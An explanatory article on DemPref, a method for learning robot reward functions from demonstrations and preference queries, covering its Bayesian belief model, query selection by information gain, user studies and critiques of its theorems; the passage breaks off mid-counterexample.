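# Learning Robot Rewards from Demonstrations and Preference Queries (DemPref)

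## What the robot has to learn, and why one kind of feedback is not enough

DemPref, short for demonstrations and preferences, is a method for teaching a robot what a person wants it to do. The person first shows the robot the task, usually by steering it. The robot then shows the person a few possible motions at a time, and the person picks the best. A program then uses the demonstrations and choices to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. The robot afterwards tries to maximise this score. A group at Stanford University developed the method, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents its full form.

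In the paper's main example, a robot arm with seven joints has to bring its gripper to a goal while staying low, so that it doesn't knock things over, and without hitting a nearby box. An engineer could try to write the reward function by hand, but would have to decide how long a detour each centimetre of clearance is worth. If clearance gets too much weight, the arm will never approach a goal close to the box, and if it gets too little, the arm will scrape past the box. Weights that work on one table may fail on another, and two owners of the same robot may want it to behave differently.

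*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) recounts two well-known failures of this kind in simulated robots. A robot that had to slide a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for high speed spun in circles instead of driving down the road. The optimisation worked in both cases, but the reward formula was wrong.

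### The reward as a weighted sum

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete motion of the robot: the sequence of its states and actions from start to finish. Features, written Φ(ξ), are a short list of numbers measured on that trajectory. For the arm there are three: the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to the box. The reward weights ω hold one number per feature and express how much the person cares about each. The reward is then

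R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ),

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

Take two invented people. The cautious one has weights (−0.6, −0.3, 0.7), so distance from the goal and height count against a motion and distance from the box counts strongly for it. The brisk one has weights (−0.9, −0.3, 0.2). With distances in units of ten centimetres, they score two motions like this:

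| Trajectory | To goal | Height | To box | Reward, cautious | Reward, brisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide detour | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.3 | −3.7 |
| B, short path | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

The cautious person prefers A and the brisk one prefers B, and all of that difference sits in ω.

In DemPref, the designer supplies the features and the robot learns only their weights. This keeps the problem small enough to solve with a handful of human answers, but it also restricts what the robot can learn. If someone dislikes jerky motion and no feature measures jerkiness, feedback cannot add that preference to the reward. The method also limits the length of the weight vector ω to at most 1. This matters little, because doubling all the weights doubles every reward without changing how the trajectories rank.

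### Showing and choosing

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the weights from demonstrations, which are trajectories the person produces. It assumes the person was roughly maximising their own reward function, and looks for the weights that explain the demonstrations. A demonstration is informative because it contains a decision at every moment of the motion.

Good demonstrations are hard to get. A joystick has fewer axes than a robot arm has joints, so steering the arm is awkward even for people who know robots. In a blog post about DemPref, the Stanford AI Lab describes a user with long experience of controlling robots whose demonstration was choppy and stopped short of the goal. Palan and colleagues add that IRL works best with demonstrations from many different environments, and building those environments for a physical robot takes time and money.

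Better controls would not remove every difficulty, because people don't always want a robot to behave as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a course in a simulator. In a later session, the same students rode as passengers in four simulated cars. One car replayed their own driving, another copied a different participant, a third drove aggressively, and the fourth drove defensively. The students didn't know that their own style was included. Overall, they preferred a car that drove significantly more defensively than they had, and they mostly didn't notice the difference. On each task, between 80 and 93 percent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 percent failed to identify which style was theirs.

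The study was small. Most participants were between 18 and 24, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks when each was analyzed separately. The students also had only four driving styles to choose from, so the one they picked may not be what they would have liked most. Still, the result suggests that IRL could learn the wrong reward even from a flawless recording of how someone drives.

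The other line of work learns rewards from people's choices between trajectories. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) is based on the observation that many motions are hard to demonstrate and just as hard to grade with a number, but a person can say which of two is better. In a preference query, the robot shows two or more trajectories and the person picks the best. The method is "active" because the program composes the queries itself, using a rule called volume removal. In a driving simulation, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not compose new trajectories for them.

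Choosing between two motions is easier than steering the robot, and because the person judges the robot's behaviour directly, the answer reflects how the robot should move rather than how the person happens to move. But each answer carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts this with demonstrations, where the robot observes an action at every time step. Palan and colleagues say that, as a result, preference-based methods take a long time to find the rough region where the right weights lie, but are quick and precise once they have found it.

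Demonstrations and preference queries are worth combining because even a clumsy demonstration can point to a rough region of possible rewards, which queries can then narrow. How well this works depends on the demonstration, because a bad one may tell the robot little or nothing about the reward, and each comparison can add at most one bit of information.

### Belief, mistakes and bits

To combine such different kinds of evidence, DemPref keeps a belief: a probability distribution over all the reward weights the person might have. In practice the program works with a large sample of weight vectors drawn from it. Bayes' rule says how an answer changes the belief. If the person answers query Q by picking trajectory q, then

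new belief(ω) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) × old belief(ω).

In words, each candidate ω gains or loses probability according to how well it would have predicted the answer. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; afterwards the program rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1.)

The rule needs a model of how people answer, and it has to allow for slips. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

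P(q | Q, ω) = exp(β R(q)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ)), with the sum over all trajectories ξ in Q.

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every answer is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the better option. For the cautious person in the table, A scores 1.7 higher than B. With β = 1 that person picks A about 85 percent of the time, and with β = 3 more than 99 percent. The same model covers demonstrations if we treat a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, usually with a different β because steering is harder than choosing.

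Suppose the robot's program considers only the cautious and the brisk weights and gives each a probability of one half. It shows A and B, and the person picks A. That answer had probability 0.85 under the cautious weights and 0.15 under the brisk ones, so these become the program's new probabilities for the two sets of weights. A second, equally informative answer favoring the cautious weights would raise their probability to about 0.97. If the second answer favored the brisk weights instead, perhaps through a slip, both probabilities would return to one half, since no single answer permanently rules out either set.

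Entropy measures how much uncertainty is left. For probabilities p it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely candidates make 1 bit, four make 2 bits, and certainty makes 0. The information gain of a query is the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy that will remain on average after the answer:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(ω) − E[H(ω | q)].

Here H is entropy and E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the entropy starts at 1 bit. Whichever trajectory the person picks, the belief ends at 85 to 15 in one direction or the other, which leaves about 0.6 bits of entropy, so the query provides about 0.4 bits of information. It would provide the full bit if the person never made mistakes, and nothing if the two trajectories were identical, because the answer would not depend on the weights.

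### How the researchers measured success

For simulated people the researchers know the true weights ω*, and can check the belief against them. The alignment score m is the average cosine similarity between ω* and weight vectors ω̄ drawn from the belief:

m = average of (ω* · ω̄) / (‖ω*‖ ‖ω̄‖).

The score equals 1 if every sampled vector points in the right direction, 0 if the belief is spread evenly over all directions, and −1 if the program has learned the opposite of what the person wants. It can slightly overstate agreement. The cautious and brisk weights have a cosine similarity of 0.82, but they rank A and B differently. The score also can't be computed for real people, because nobody knows their true weights, so in the user studies the researchers asked for ratings.

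The experiments draw on five tasks:

- **Linear dynamical system:** an abstract system with six state values, which serve directly as the features, and three control inputs.
- **Driver:** a car on a simulated highway, with features for its distance from the lane's centre, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance to other cars.
- **Tosser:** a simulated robot that throws a capsule-shaped object into baskets. The features are how far and how high the object flies, how often it flips and how close to a basket it ends up.
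- **Lunar Lander:** a simulated spacecraft that must settle on a landing pad. Its average and final distance to the pad count, along with its angle and velocity.
- **Fetch:** the arm with the goal and the box, in simulation and on a physical Fetch robot.

The simulated users answer queries according to the same kind of probability formula that the program uses to interpret their answers. This tests the mathematics cleanly, but it doesn't show what happens when real people make other kinds of mistakes. The user studies matter more for that question.

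### How the method came together

Palan and colleagues introduced DemPref at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2019. That version chose its queries by volume removal. It could also include the demonstration as one of the options and ask for a ranking, a variant they called iterated correction. Later that year, at the Conference on Robot Learning, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) replaced volume removal with information gain and added a rule for when to stop asking, but used no demonstrations.

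The journal paper combines the two. It appeared as a preprint in 2020, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) published the final version online in the *International Journal of Robotics Research*, which included it in a 2022 issue. Much of the evidence, including both user studies, comes from the conference papers. One study compares DemPref with IRL but uses volume removal to choose the queries, and the other tests information gain without demonstrations, so neither tests the combined method with people. The journal version mainly adds a theorem that collecting demonstrations before queries yields at least as much information as the reverse order, and a simulation experiment to check it.

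The assembled method runs as follows:

1. The person gives the robot one or more demonstrations.
2. The program forms a first belief from them, with more probability on weights under which the demonstrations score well.
3. It searches for the preference query with the highest expected information gain, after subtracting a cost for the person's time or effort.
4. If even the best query costs more than it is worth, the program stops and returns its belief.
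5. Otherwise the robot shows the trajectories, the person picks one, the program updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and the process goes back to step 3.

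## How demonstrations set the first belief, and why they come first

DemPref starts by turning the demonstrations into a belief about the reward weights, before the robot has asked anything. Bıyık and colleagues derive this belief from Bayes' rule. If D stands for the set of demonstrations, then

b⁰(ω) ∝ P(ω) · P(D | ω).

P(ω) is the belief before any data. DemPref treats all weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely at that point, so P(ω) is a constant. P(D | ω) is the probability that a person with weights ω would produce these demonstrations. The derivation assumes that the person doesn't think about earlier demonstrations when giving a new one, so the probabilities of the separate demonstrations multiply. Under the Boltzmann model each of them is proportional to exp(β ω · Φ(ξ)). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives

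b⁰(ω) ∝ P(ω) · exp(β ω · ΣΦ(ξ)), with the sum over all demonstrations ξ.

The researchers set β for demonstrations to 0.02 in most experiments. That number means little by itself, because doubling all the feature values has the same effect as doubling β.

In an invented example, a robot has two features and three candidate weight vectors, (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), all equally likely at first. The person gives one demonstration with features (1, 4), and β is 0.5. The demonstration's reward is 1 under the first candidate, 3.55 under the second and 4 under the third. Multiplying these rewards by β and taking exponentials gives 1.65, 5.90 and 7.39, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.11, 0.40 and 0.49. The demonstration makes it unlikely that the person cares only about the first feature, but it hardly separates the other two candidates. A useful preference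 query would now show two trajectories that those two candidates rank differently.

### The missing sum

The published formula leaves out part of the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the model for demonstrations in full:

P(ξ | ω) = exp(β ω · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β ω · Φ(ξ′)), where the sum is over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have produced.

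The sum changes with ω, so it matters when we use Bayes' rule to compare different values of ω. It makes no difference when we compare trajectories under one fixed ω, because it is then the same for every trajectory. Bıyık and colleagues and Palan and colleagues both print the belief without the sum.

The following calculation, which is not in either paper, illustrates this effect. Suppose the person in the example could have produced only one other trajectory, with features (4, 1). Now suppose we add 5 to the first feature of both trajectories, as if we had measured a distance from a different starting point.

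| Probability of each candidate | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Full rule | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Printed formula, 5 added | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Full rule, 5 added | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The shift doesn't change how the two trajectories compare, and the full rule gives the same answer as before. But under the printed formula, (0, 1) goes from the most likely candidate to the least likely.

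This happens because the printed formula favours weights that point in the same direction as the demonstration's own features, whatever else the person could have done. That could be a serious problem for the Fetch arm, whose features are distances and so are never negative. With raw distances, the formula would favour a positive weight on distance from the goal, so a person who steers the arm towards the goal would teach the robot to stay away from it.

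Subtracting the average features of the possible trajectories removes most of the error. In the example, the average is (2.5, 2.5), so the demonstration becomes (−1.5, 1.5), and the printed formula gives 0.13, 0.28 and 0.59, with or without the added 5. The approximation also improves as β gets smaller. A robot usually has too many possible trajectories to compute the full sum, but Jeon and colleagues list several ways to approximate it, including sampling. Demonstrations did help in DemPref's experiments, so the scaling of the features may have kept the error small there. That scaling is worth checking when implementing the method from the printed formula.

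### How many demonstrations to give

Bıyık and colleagues tested the first step on Driver, Lunar Lander and the simulated Fetch arm. They chose sensible true weights for each task and used an optimiser to produce demonstrations that score well under them. The program received zero, one or three demonstrations, then used volume removal to choose 25 queries for a simulated user to answer. The researchers ran each condition eight times.

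One demonstration helped on all three tasks. With one demonstration and 10 queries, the program reached an alignment score that took 30 queries alone on Driver, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Fetch. (Two of these figures are higher than the 25 queries in the stated design, so either the runs without demonstrations went on for longer or the researchers extrapolated.)

Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. They helped on Lunar Lander, but on Driver they helped only during the first 10 queries, and on Fetch they did worse than one demonstration, though still better than none. The researchers attribute the Fetch result to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations on that task, since several poor ones concentrate the belief around the wrong weights. This would make sense for human demonstrations, because people may repeat the same mistake each time they steer the arm, and the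 formula treats every repetition as independent evidence. In this experiment, however, an optimiser produced the demonstrations, so any poor quality would have to come from the optimiser. The missing sum could also have caused this, since three demonstrations push the belief three times as hard in whatever direction the formula favours. The published results don't settle which explanation is right. The researchers found that a single demonstration reliably improved results on every task, and they used one in their user study.

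Choosing β too high has a similar effect to adding more poor demonstrations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the paper's grid-world simulations, overestimating β harmed reward learning much more than underestimating it. A low β is therefore the safer guess if nobody knows how well a person can steer the robot.

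Iterated correction is the 2019 variant that keeps the demonstration among the options. The trajectory the person ranks highest then replaces the demonstration in the next query. Palan and colleagues found that this helped most after a poor demonstration. On Driver, 10 queries with the variant were as effective as far more than 25 without it.

### Features the teacher neglected

A poor demonstration is often good in some respects and bad in others. Someone steering a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and ignore how close it comes to a laptop. The belief will then include an estimate of how much the person cares about keeping the cup away from the laptop, but this estimate will mostly reflect chance.

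Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) argue in *Asking Smarter Questions* that a belief built from demonstrations inherits their errors on neglected features, so the program uses its first queries to correct those errors. They propose trusting the demonstrations on some features and not on others.

The program must first identify which features the person neglected. It uses a technique from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team. When people attend to a feature, they keep it fairly steady from one demonstration to the next, so wide variation suggests neglect. A language model separately picks out features that are irrelevant to the task. In the earlier paper, the robot named the neglected features and asked for more demonstrations. The later paper uses preference queries instead, so the person doesn't have to retry something they already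 found hard.

The program then edits the belief by keeping what the demonstrations showed about the well-supervised features, flattening the belief about the neglected ones, and pushing the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing queries by information gain leads to questions about them.

The team tested this with a simulated seven-joint arm that carried a utensil past a stove or a coffee cup past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. Like DemPref's final version, the standard method combined an unedited belief from demonstrations with queries chosen by information gain. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. Averaged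 over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief beat the standard method by 13.0 percent after 5 queries and by 11.3 percent after 10. The largest gap was 30.8 percent, after 4 queries in the stove scene with two neglected features.

Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features. When the method wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence, started from a worse belief, and needed queries to recover. Real people probably give neglected features some attention, but the simulated teacher ignored them completely, which is the easiest possible case for the method.

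The team also ran a study with 12 people, who saw the coffee scene on a screen. Each participant tried four conditions: the standard or the edited belief, with or without an explanation that named the neglected feature and asked them to focus on it. In each condition, they answered 10 queries for a task where the neglected feature was the laptop and 10 for a task where it was the distance to a person. The researchers told them the four objectives beforehand and showed them three good trajectories.

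After 10 queries, the edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than the sum of their effects alone. Each alone helped about as much as the other. Participants found queries with explanations easier to answer, and their average workload rating fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. They didn't significantly favour any condition when they ranked all four, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

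A simulated teacher, rather than the participants, supplied the same flawed demonstrations for everyone, and the researchers gave the program the features that the teacher had neglected. The study therefore supports the editing step and the explanations, but it didn't test whether the program can detect what a real person neglected.

### Does the order matter?

DemPref collects demonstrations before choosing its queries. Bıyık and colleagues argue for this order in their Theorem 2, which holds that it yields at least as much information about the weights as the reverse. The intuition is that a demonstration contains the same information whenever it is collected, but the program can choose better queries after seeing one.

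The proof splits the total information into two parts:

I(ω; D, q₁, q₂, …) = I(ω; D) + I(ω; q₁, q₂, … | D).

The proof splits the information gained into what the demonstrations reveal and what the answers add once the demonstrations are known. The first part is the same whether the demonstrations or the questions come first, provided that people would demonstrate in the same way before and after answering questions. The proof then asserts that the second part is at least as large when the program chooses its questions after seeing the demonstrations.

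For a single question this is true by definition. The program picks the question with the highest information gain under its current belief, so a question picked under another belief can't do better. With several questions the argument is incomplete, because the program picks them one at a time without planning ahead. A series of questions that each look best at the time can yield less information in total than another series. The same paper acknowledges that choosing queries greedily by information gain has no theoretical guarantees.

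An invented example shows how the inequality can fail. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates for the weights, numbered 1 to 4, and three possible questions that people answer without mistakes:

- Question A separates candidates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4.
- Question B separates candidates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4.
- Question C separates candidate 4 from the rest.

If the program asks before it sees a demonstration, A and B are worth 1 bit each and C is worth 0.81. The program asks A and B, and the answers give it the full 2 bits needed to identify the right candidate.

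Now suppose the demonstration comes first, and that it points to the right candidate half the time and to each wrong one a sixth of the time. If it points to candidate 4, its probability rises to one half and the others fall to one sixth each. C now splits the belief evenly and would give 1 bit of information, while A and B would give 0.92 each, so the program asks C. If the answer rules out candidate 4, three candidates are left, and one more question can't always tell them apart. Averaged over both answers to C, a third of a bit of uncertainty remains after the second question. If the demonstration points to any other candidate, two questions still identify the right one. Overall, the program gains about 1.92 bits with the demonstration first and 2 bits with the questions first.

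The loss is small, and the example had to be constructed to show it. The example shows that the theorem needs an extra assumption when there is more than one question, but the intuition may still hold in most real cases.

The simulations suggest that demonstrations should come first. Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random reward functions for each of four tasks: the linear dynamical system, Driver, Tosser and Fetch. In one condition, the program received a demonstration and then asked 15 queries. In another, it chose the queries without the demonstration, and the researchers added the demonstration to the belief afterwards. A third condition had no demonstration.

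Leaving out the demonstration clearly hurt results, especially after only a few queries. Whether it came before or after the queries mattered much less. Alignment scores were consistently but only slightly higher with the demonstration first, and the gap was especially small on Fetch. The demonstration was nearly perfect, since the researchers used the best trajectory in a large precomputed set and raised β to 0.2 to reflect its quality. They used only one because more demonstrations would have made the difference between the two orders very small.

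### Letting the program choose the kind of feedback

Theorem 2 assumes that the person will give a demonstration at some point. It doesn't address whether the demonstration is worth the effort or whether another question would be more useful. Other researchers have studied this by letting a program choose the kind of feedback as well as the content of each query.

In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues let a program request either a demonstration or a comparison. It did best by requesting demonstrations early, when it knew little about the reward, and comparisons later. They took this as support for the order that Palan and colleagues had fixed by hand.

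*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that can ask for a demonstration, a preference between two trajectories, a correction to a trajectory, or a label of good or bad. For each query, the program estimated the information gain of every option and picked the highest. When all options took the user the same effort, it asked for a demonstration first and then almost entirely for preferences in the three domains where demonstrations were available, though in Lunar Lander it occasionally went back to demonstrations. In the fourth domain, which did not allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to preferences.

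This pattern changed when the researchers assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference and 5 to a verdict, and divided each option's information gain by the logarithm of its cost. The logarithm narrows the differences, so the divisor for a demonstration was less than twice that for a verdict. Even so, the program chose verdicts much more often, and in the linear dynamical system it chose them from the start. The cost figures were only illustrative, but steering a real arm takes more effort than judging a motion.

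INQUIRE also learned more accurately on average than DemPref, and its advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same situation. Repeated demonstrations from one starting point are nearly identical, so the second and third add little. But the comparison used the older version of DemPref, with volume removal and three demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from choosing the kind of feedback.

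The simulated teachers in both experiments made no mistakes, which favours demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues varied how reliable the simulated person was and found that demonstrations gave the most information when the person was highly rational, but comparisons gave more when the person was very noisy. This was true even when demonstrations and comparisons had the same rationality coefficient. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from all possible trajectories, many of which reveal little about the reward. For a comparison, the program can choose two trajectories whose ranking would be informative. They conclude that it is insufficient to always start with demonstrations, as DemPref does.

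They also tested this with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons with little trouble. Measuring each person's reliability separately for the two kinds of feedback improved the learned rewards, especially when the program could choose which kind to request. For a robot arm that is hard to steer, a few practice demonstrations with a known goal could therefore help decide whether to start with a demonstration at all.

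## How the robot chooses its questions and when it stops

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated people. Palan and colleagues also tested DemPref on the physical Fetch arm with 15 real people, six of whom had worked with robots before. Each participant trained the robot once with an IRL system and once with DemPref, in varying order. The IRL system learned from five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the gripper from a keyboard. DemPref learned from one demonstration and 15 preference queries, selected using volume removal. In simulation, the two systems had come about equally close to the true weights with these amounts of data.

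A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot on each learned reward, and participants watched three of the resulting motions per system, in layouts that differed from the one used in training. They judged that DemPref's robot did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for training a robot in the future (p = 0.02 for each). They didn't rate it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about waiting for the queries, which took about 45 seconds each to generate, or more than 11 minutes in total. One also found the queries hard to understand.

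The IRL robot often didn't reach for the goal, because it had learned too large a weight on distance from the box. In one test layout, the box was closer to the robot than in training. Going near the box lost more reward than reaching the goal would gain, so the arm stayed away from both. The researchers expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have helped IRL. The sum missing from DemPref's printed belief formula may also have contributed. If the IRL system used the same formula, each demonstration would have raised the weight on distance from the box, and five would have raised it more than one.

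The study supports replacing four of the five demonstrations with queries, but it doesn't show how much the remaining demonstration contributed, because no participant trained a robot with queries alone.

### Why volume removal can pick useless questions

Volume removal scores a query by how much of the belief its answer is expected to delete. When Bayes' rule has taken an answer into account but the program has not yet rescaled the belief, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the volume removed. If p is the average probability of an answer across the belief, that answer leaves p and removes 1 − p. The expected volume removed is then

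Σ p(1 − p) = 1 − Σ p², with the sum over the possible answers.

This is largest when all the answers are equally likely. For two trajectories the maximum is 0.5.

But answers can be equally likely either because the candidates disagree about which trajectory is better or because the trajectories are so similar that anyone would have to guess. Volume removal doesn't distinguish between these cases. Bıyık and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that a query whose options are all identical gets the highest possible score, even though its answer leaves the belief unchanged.

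*Asking Easy Questions* gives a less extreme example. A robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and it considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal would split this range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, two speeds that few people could tell apart.

The rule had still worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain in the same paper that the optimiser usually found a query that scored higher than similar queries but not the highest overall. Such a query can be more informative than the highest-scoring one, which is useless. A more powerful optimiser could therefore have made the robot's questions worse.

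### Scoring questions by information gain

DemPref's final version chooses queries by information gain instead, which can also be written in terms of the answer:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, ω)].

The first term is the program's uncertainty about which answer the person will give. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would be even with the weights known. A query scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

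Here are three invented queries with two options each:

| Query | Volume removed | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: under every candidate, the person guesses | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Decisive: half the candidates always favour one option, half the other | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Decisive, but people answer correctly only 90% of the time | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

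Volume removal rates all three equally, while information gain rejects the coin flip. (The volume scores follow the formula that the program computes. A line in the printed proof of Theorem 1 squares the probabilities before averaging them over the candidates, which would give the decisive query a score of 0. The theorem is true either way.)

The program computes the information gain from the probability of each answer under each sampled weight vector. This takes about as much computation as volume removal. In the main experiments, the program searched 500,000 random queries with precomputed features.

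The program estimates how easy a question is for people using only its model of how they choose. Under the Boltzmann model, a choice is easy whenever the difference in reward is large. A person may still struggle if the trajectories differ in several ways at once, or if the important difference is hard to see.

### The "About Equal" option

A person who has to choose between two similar trajectories may give an answer that is mostly noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested queries with a third option, "About Equal". The probability of picking the first trajectory becomes

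P(ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁))),

and likewise for the second. The probability of "About Equal" is

(exp(2δ) − 1) · P(ξ₁) · P(ξ₂).

The parameter δ is the smallest reward difference the person notices. When δ = 0, the person never chooses the third option, and the formula becomes the ordinary Boltzmann model with β = 1.

The researchers used δ = 1. The cautious person from the first section, whose rewards for trajectories A and B differ by 1.7, would pick A 67 percent of the time, "About Equal" 27 percent of the time, and B 6 percent of the time. Without the "About Equal" option, the same person would wrongly pick B 15 percent of the time.

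The "About Equal" option also removes the exact failure in Theorem 1, because identical trajectories no longer make all the answers equally likely. The model predicts "About Equal" 46 percent of the time and each trajectory 27 percent. However, a query with identical trajectories still removes a volume of 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three answers, even though its information gain is still 0.

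### How the two rules compared

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on the linear dynamical system, Driver, Tosser and Fetch, using 100 random reward functions for each task. Information gain produced higher alignment scores on all four, with and without the "About Equal" option. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its queries, especially the early ones. The "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers under both rules, and it still helped when the program had to learn each user's δ. Discarding the "About Equal" answers slowed learning on every task except the linear dynamical system, where it made little difference.

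The researchers then ran studies with 15 people on the simulated Driver and Tosser tasks and 12 people on the physical Fetch arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 queries in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. The queries had no "About Equal" option.

Participants found the information gain queries easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with information gain, and the difference was significant on Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005) but not on Fetch. At the end of the Driver and Tosser sessions, they compared two trajectories, one optimised for the reward learned with each rule, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The survey asked how far they agreed that this trajectory matched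 their preferences better. This wording may have slightly favoured it, since people tend to agree with statements. The researchers skipped this comparison on Fetch because optimising the arm's trajectories would have taken too long.

Like the earlier Fetch study, these studies tested only part of the final method, since they describe no demonstrations.

*APReL*, by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, describes a software library that can generate several queries at once, so the person spends less time waiting between them. The person has to answer more queries, however, because the program can't adapt to each answer within a batch. The highest-scoring queries also tend to be nearly identical, so the library's better batch methods choose a varied set from among them. The library also includes other rules for choosing queries, some of which need fewer answers when the goal is only to find the best trajectory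 and not the whole reward function.

Information gain was still the standard rule in late 2026, when Merker and colleagues used it, but it isn't always the most efficient. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares three rules in a simulated human–robot system. Reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10 percent took 958 answers with random queries, 563 with information gain, and 413 with a rule called boundary lookahead. Boundary lookahead includes information gain in its score but concentrates on cases where the preferred option is still unclear. When there are many outcome dimensions, information gain alone can favour queries about regions where the data provide little information and the candidate rewards differ only because they extrapolate differently.

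### What the person learns from the questions

An easy, informative question can still give the person a false impression of what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it might show the person a low motion that stacks the dishes and a high motion that doesn't. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer, but the person may conclude that it doesn't know where the dishes go.

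Their remedy adds a second term to the score of each query:

information gain + λ · (how strongly the person would believe what the robot has actually learned).

The designer sets λ. The program estimates the second term by assuming that people expect the options to resemble the robot's learned behaviour. If both motions stack the dishes but carry them at different heights, people should infer that the robot has learned to stack them but is unsure how high to carry them. As the robot's belief narrows, less information is left to gain, so the second term increasingly determines which query the robot chooses, and later queries show people what it has learned.

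In an online survey, 50 people watched queries that the program had chosen only to show what it knew, and they correctly identified which preferences it was unsure about. The researchers then compared the combined score with information gain alone in a study where 10 people taught a Fetch robot three tasks. Participants rated the resulting behaviour about equally well under the two methods (5.9 and 5.5 out of 7, p = 0.233). But the combined score raised the average rating for how easy the queries were from 4.1 to 5.4, and for how well they revealed the robot's learning from 3.1 to 5.2.

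A second study asked 10 new participants to stop teaching once they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four queries. With information gain alone, participants answered all 12 available queries without deciding to deploy the robot. With the combined score, they deployed it after about six. The samples were small, but the large difference suggests that choosing questions only for how informative they are can make teaching take longer, even though such questions are meant to save time. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their journal paper.

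### When to stop asking

DemPref scores each query by its information gain minus a penalty, which can reflect how long the query takes or how hard it is to interpret. According to Theorem 3, the program should stop if and only if every query's score is negative.

If a question is worth more than its cost, asking it and then stopping is better than stopping immediately, which proves one half of the theorem. The other half is that if no single question is worth its cost, no series of questions is either. The proof adds up what the first answer reveals, what the second adds to it, and so on. It then uses submodularity, which means that, on average, a question adds no more after other answers than it would by itself. So if every question by itself is worth less than its cost, the whole series is worth less than its total cost.

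This argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance. But DemPref chooses each question based on the previous answers, which can make a series of questions more valuable than the proof allows.

The following counterexample is not in the papers. Suppose the program has to learn two unknown bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has three possible questions, which people answer without mistakes:

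- **A** reveals a. It is worth 1 bit and costs 1.01.
- **X** reveals b if a = 0. If a = 1, the answer is always 0. It is worth 0.81 bits and costs 0.82.
- **Y** reveals b if a = 1. If a = 0, the answer is always 0. It is also worth 0.81 bits and costs 0.82.

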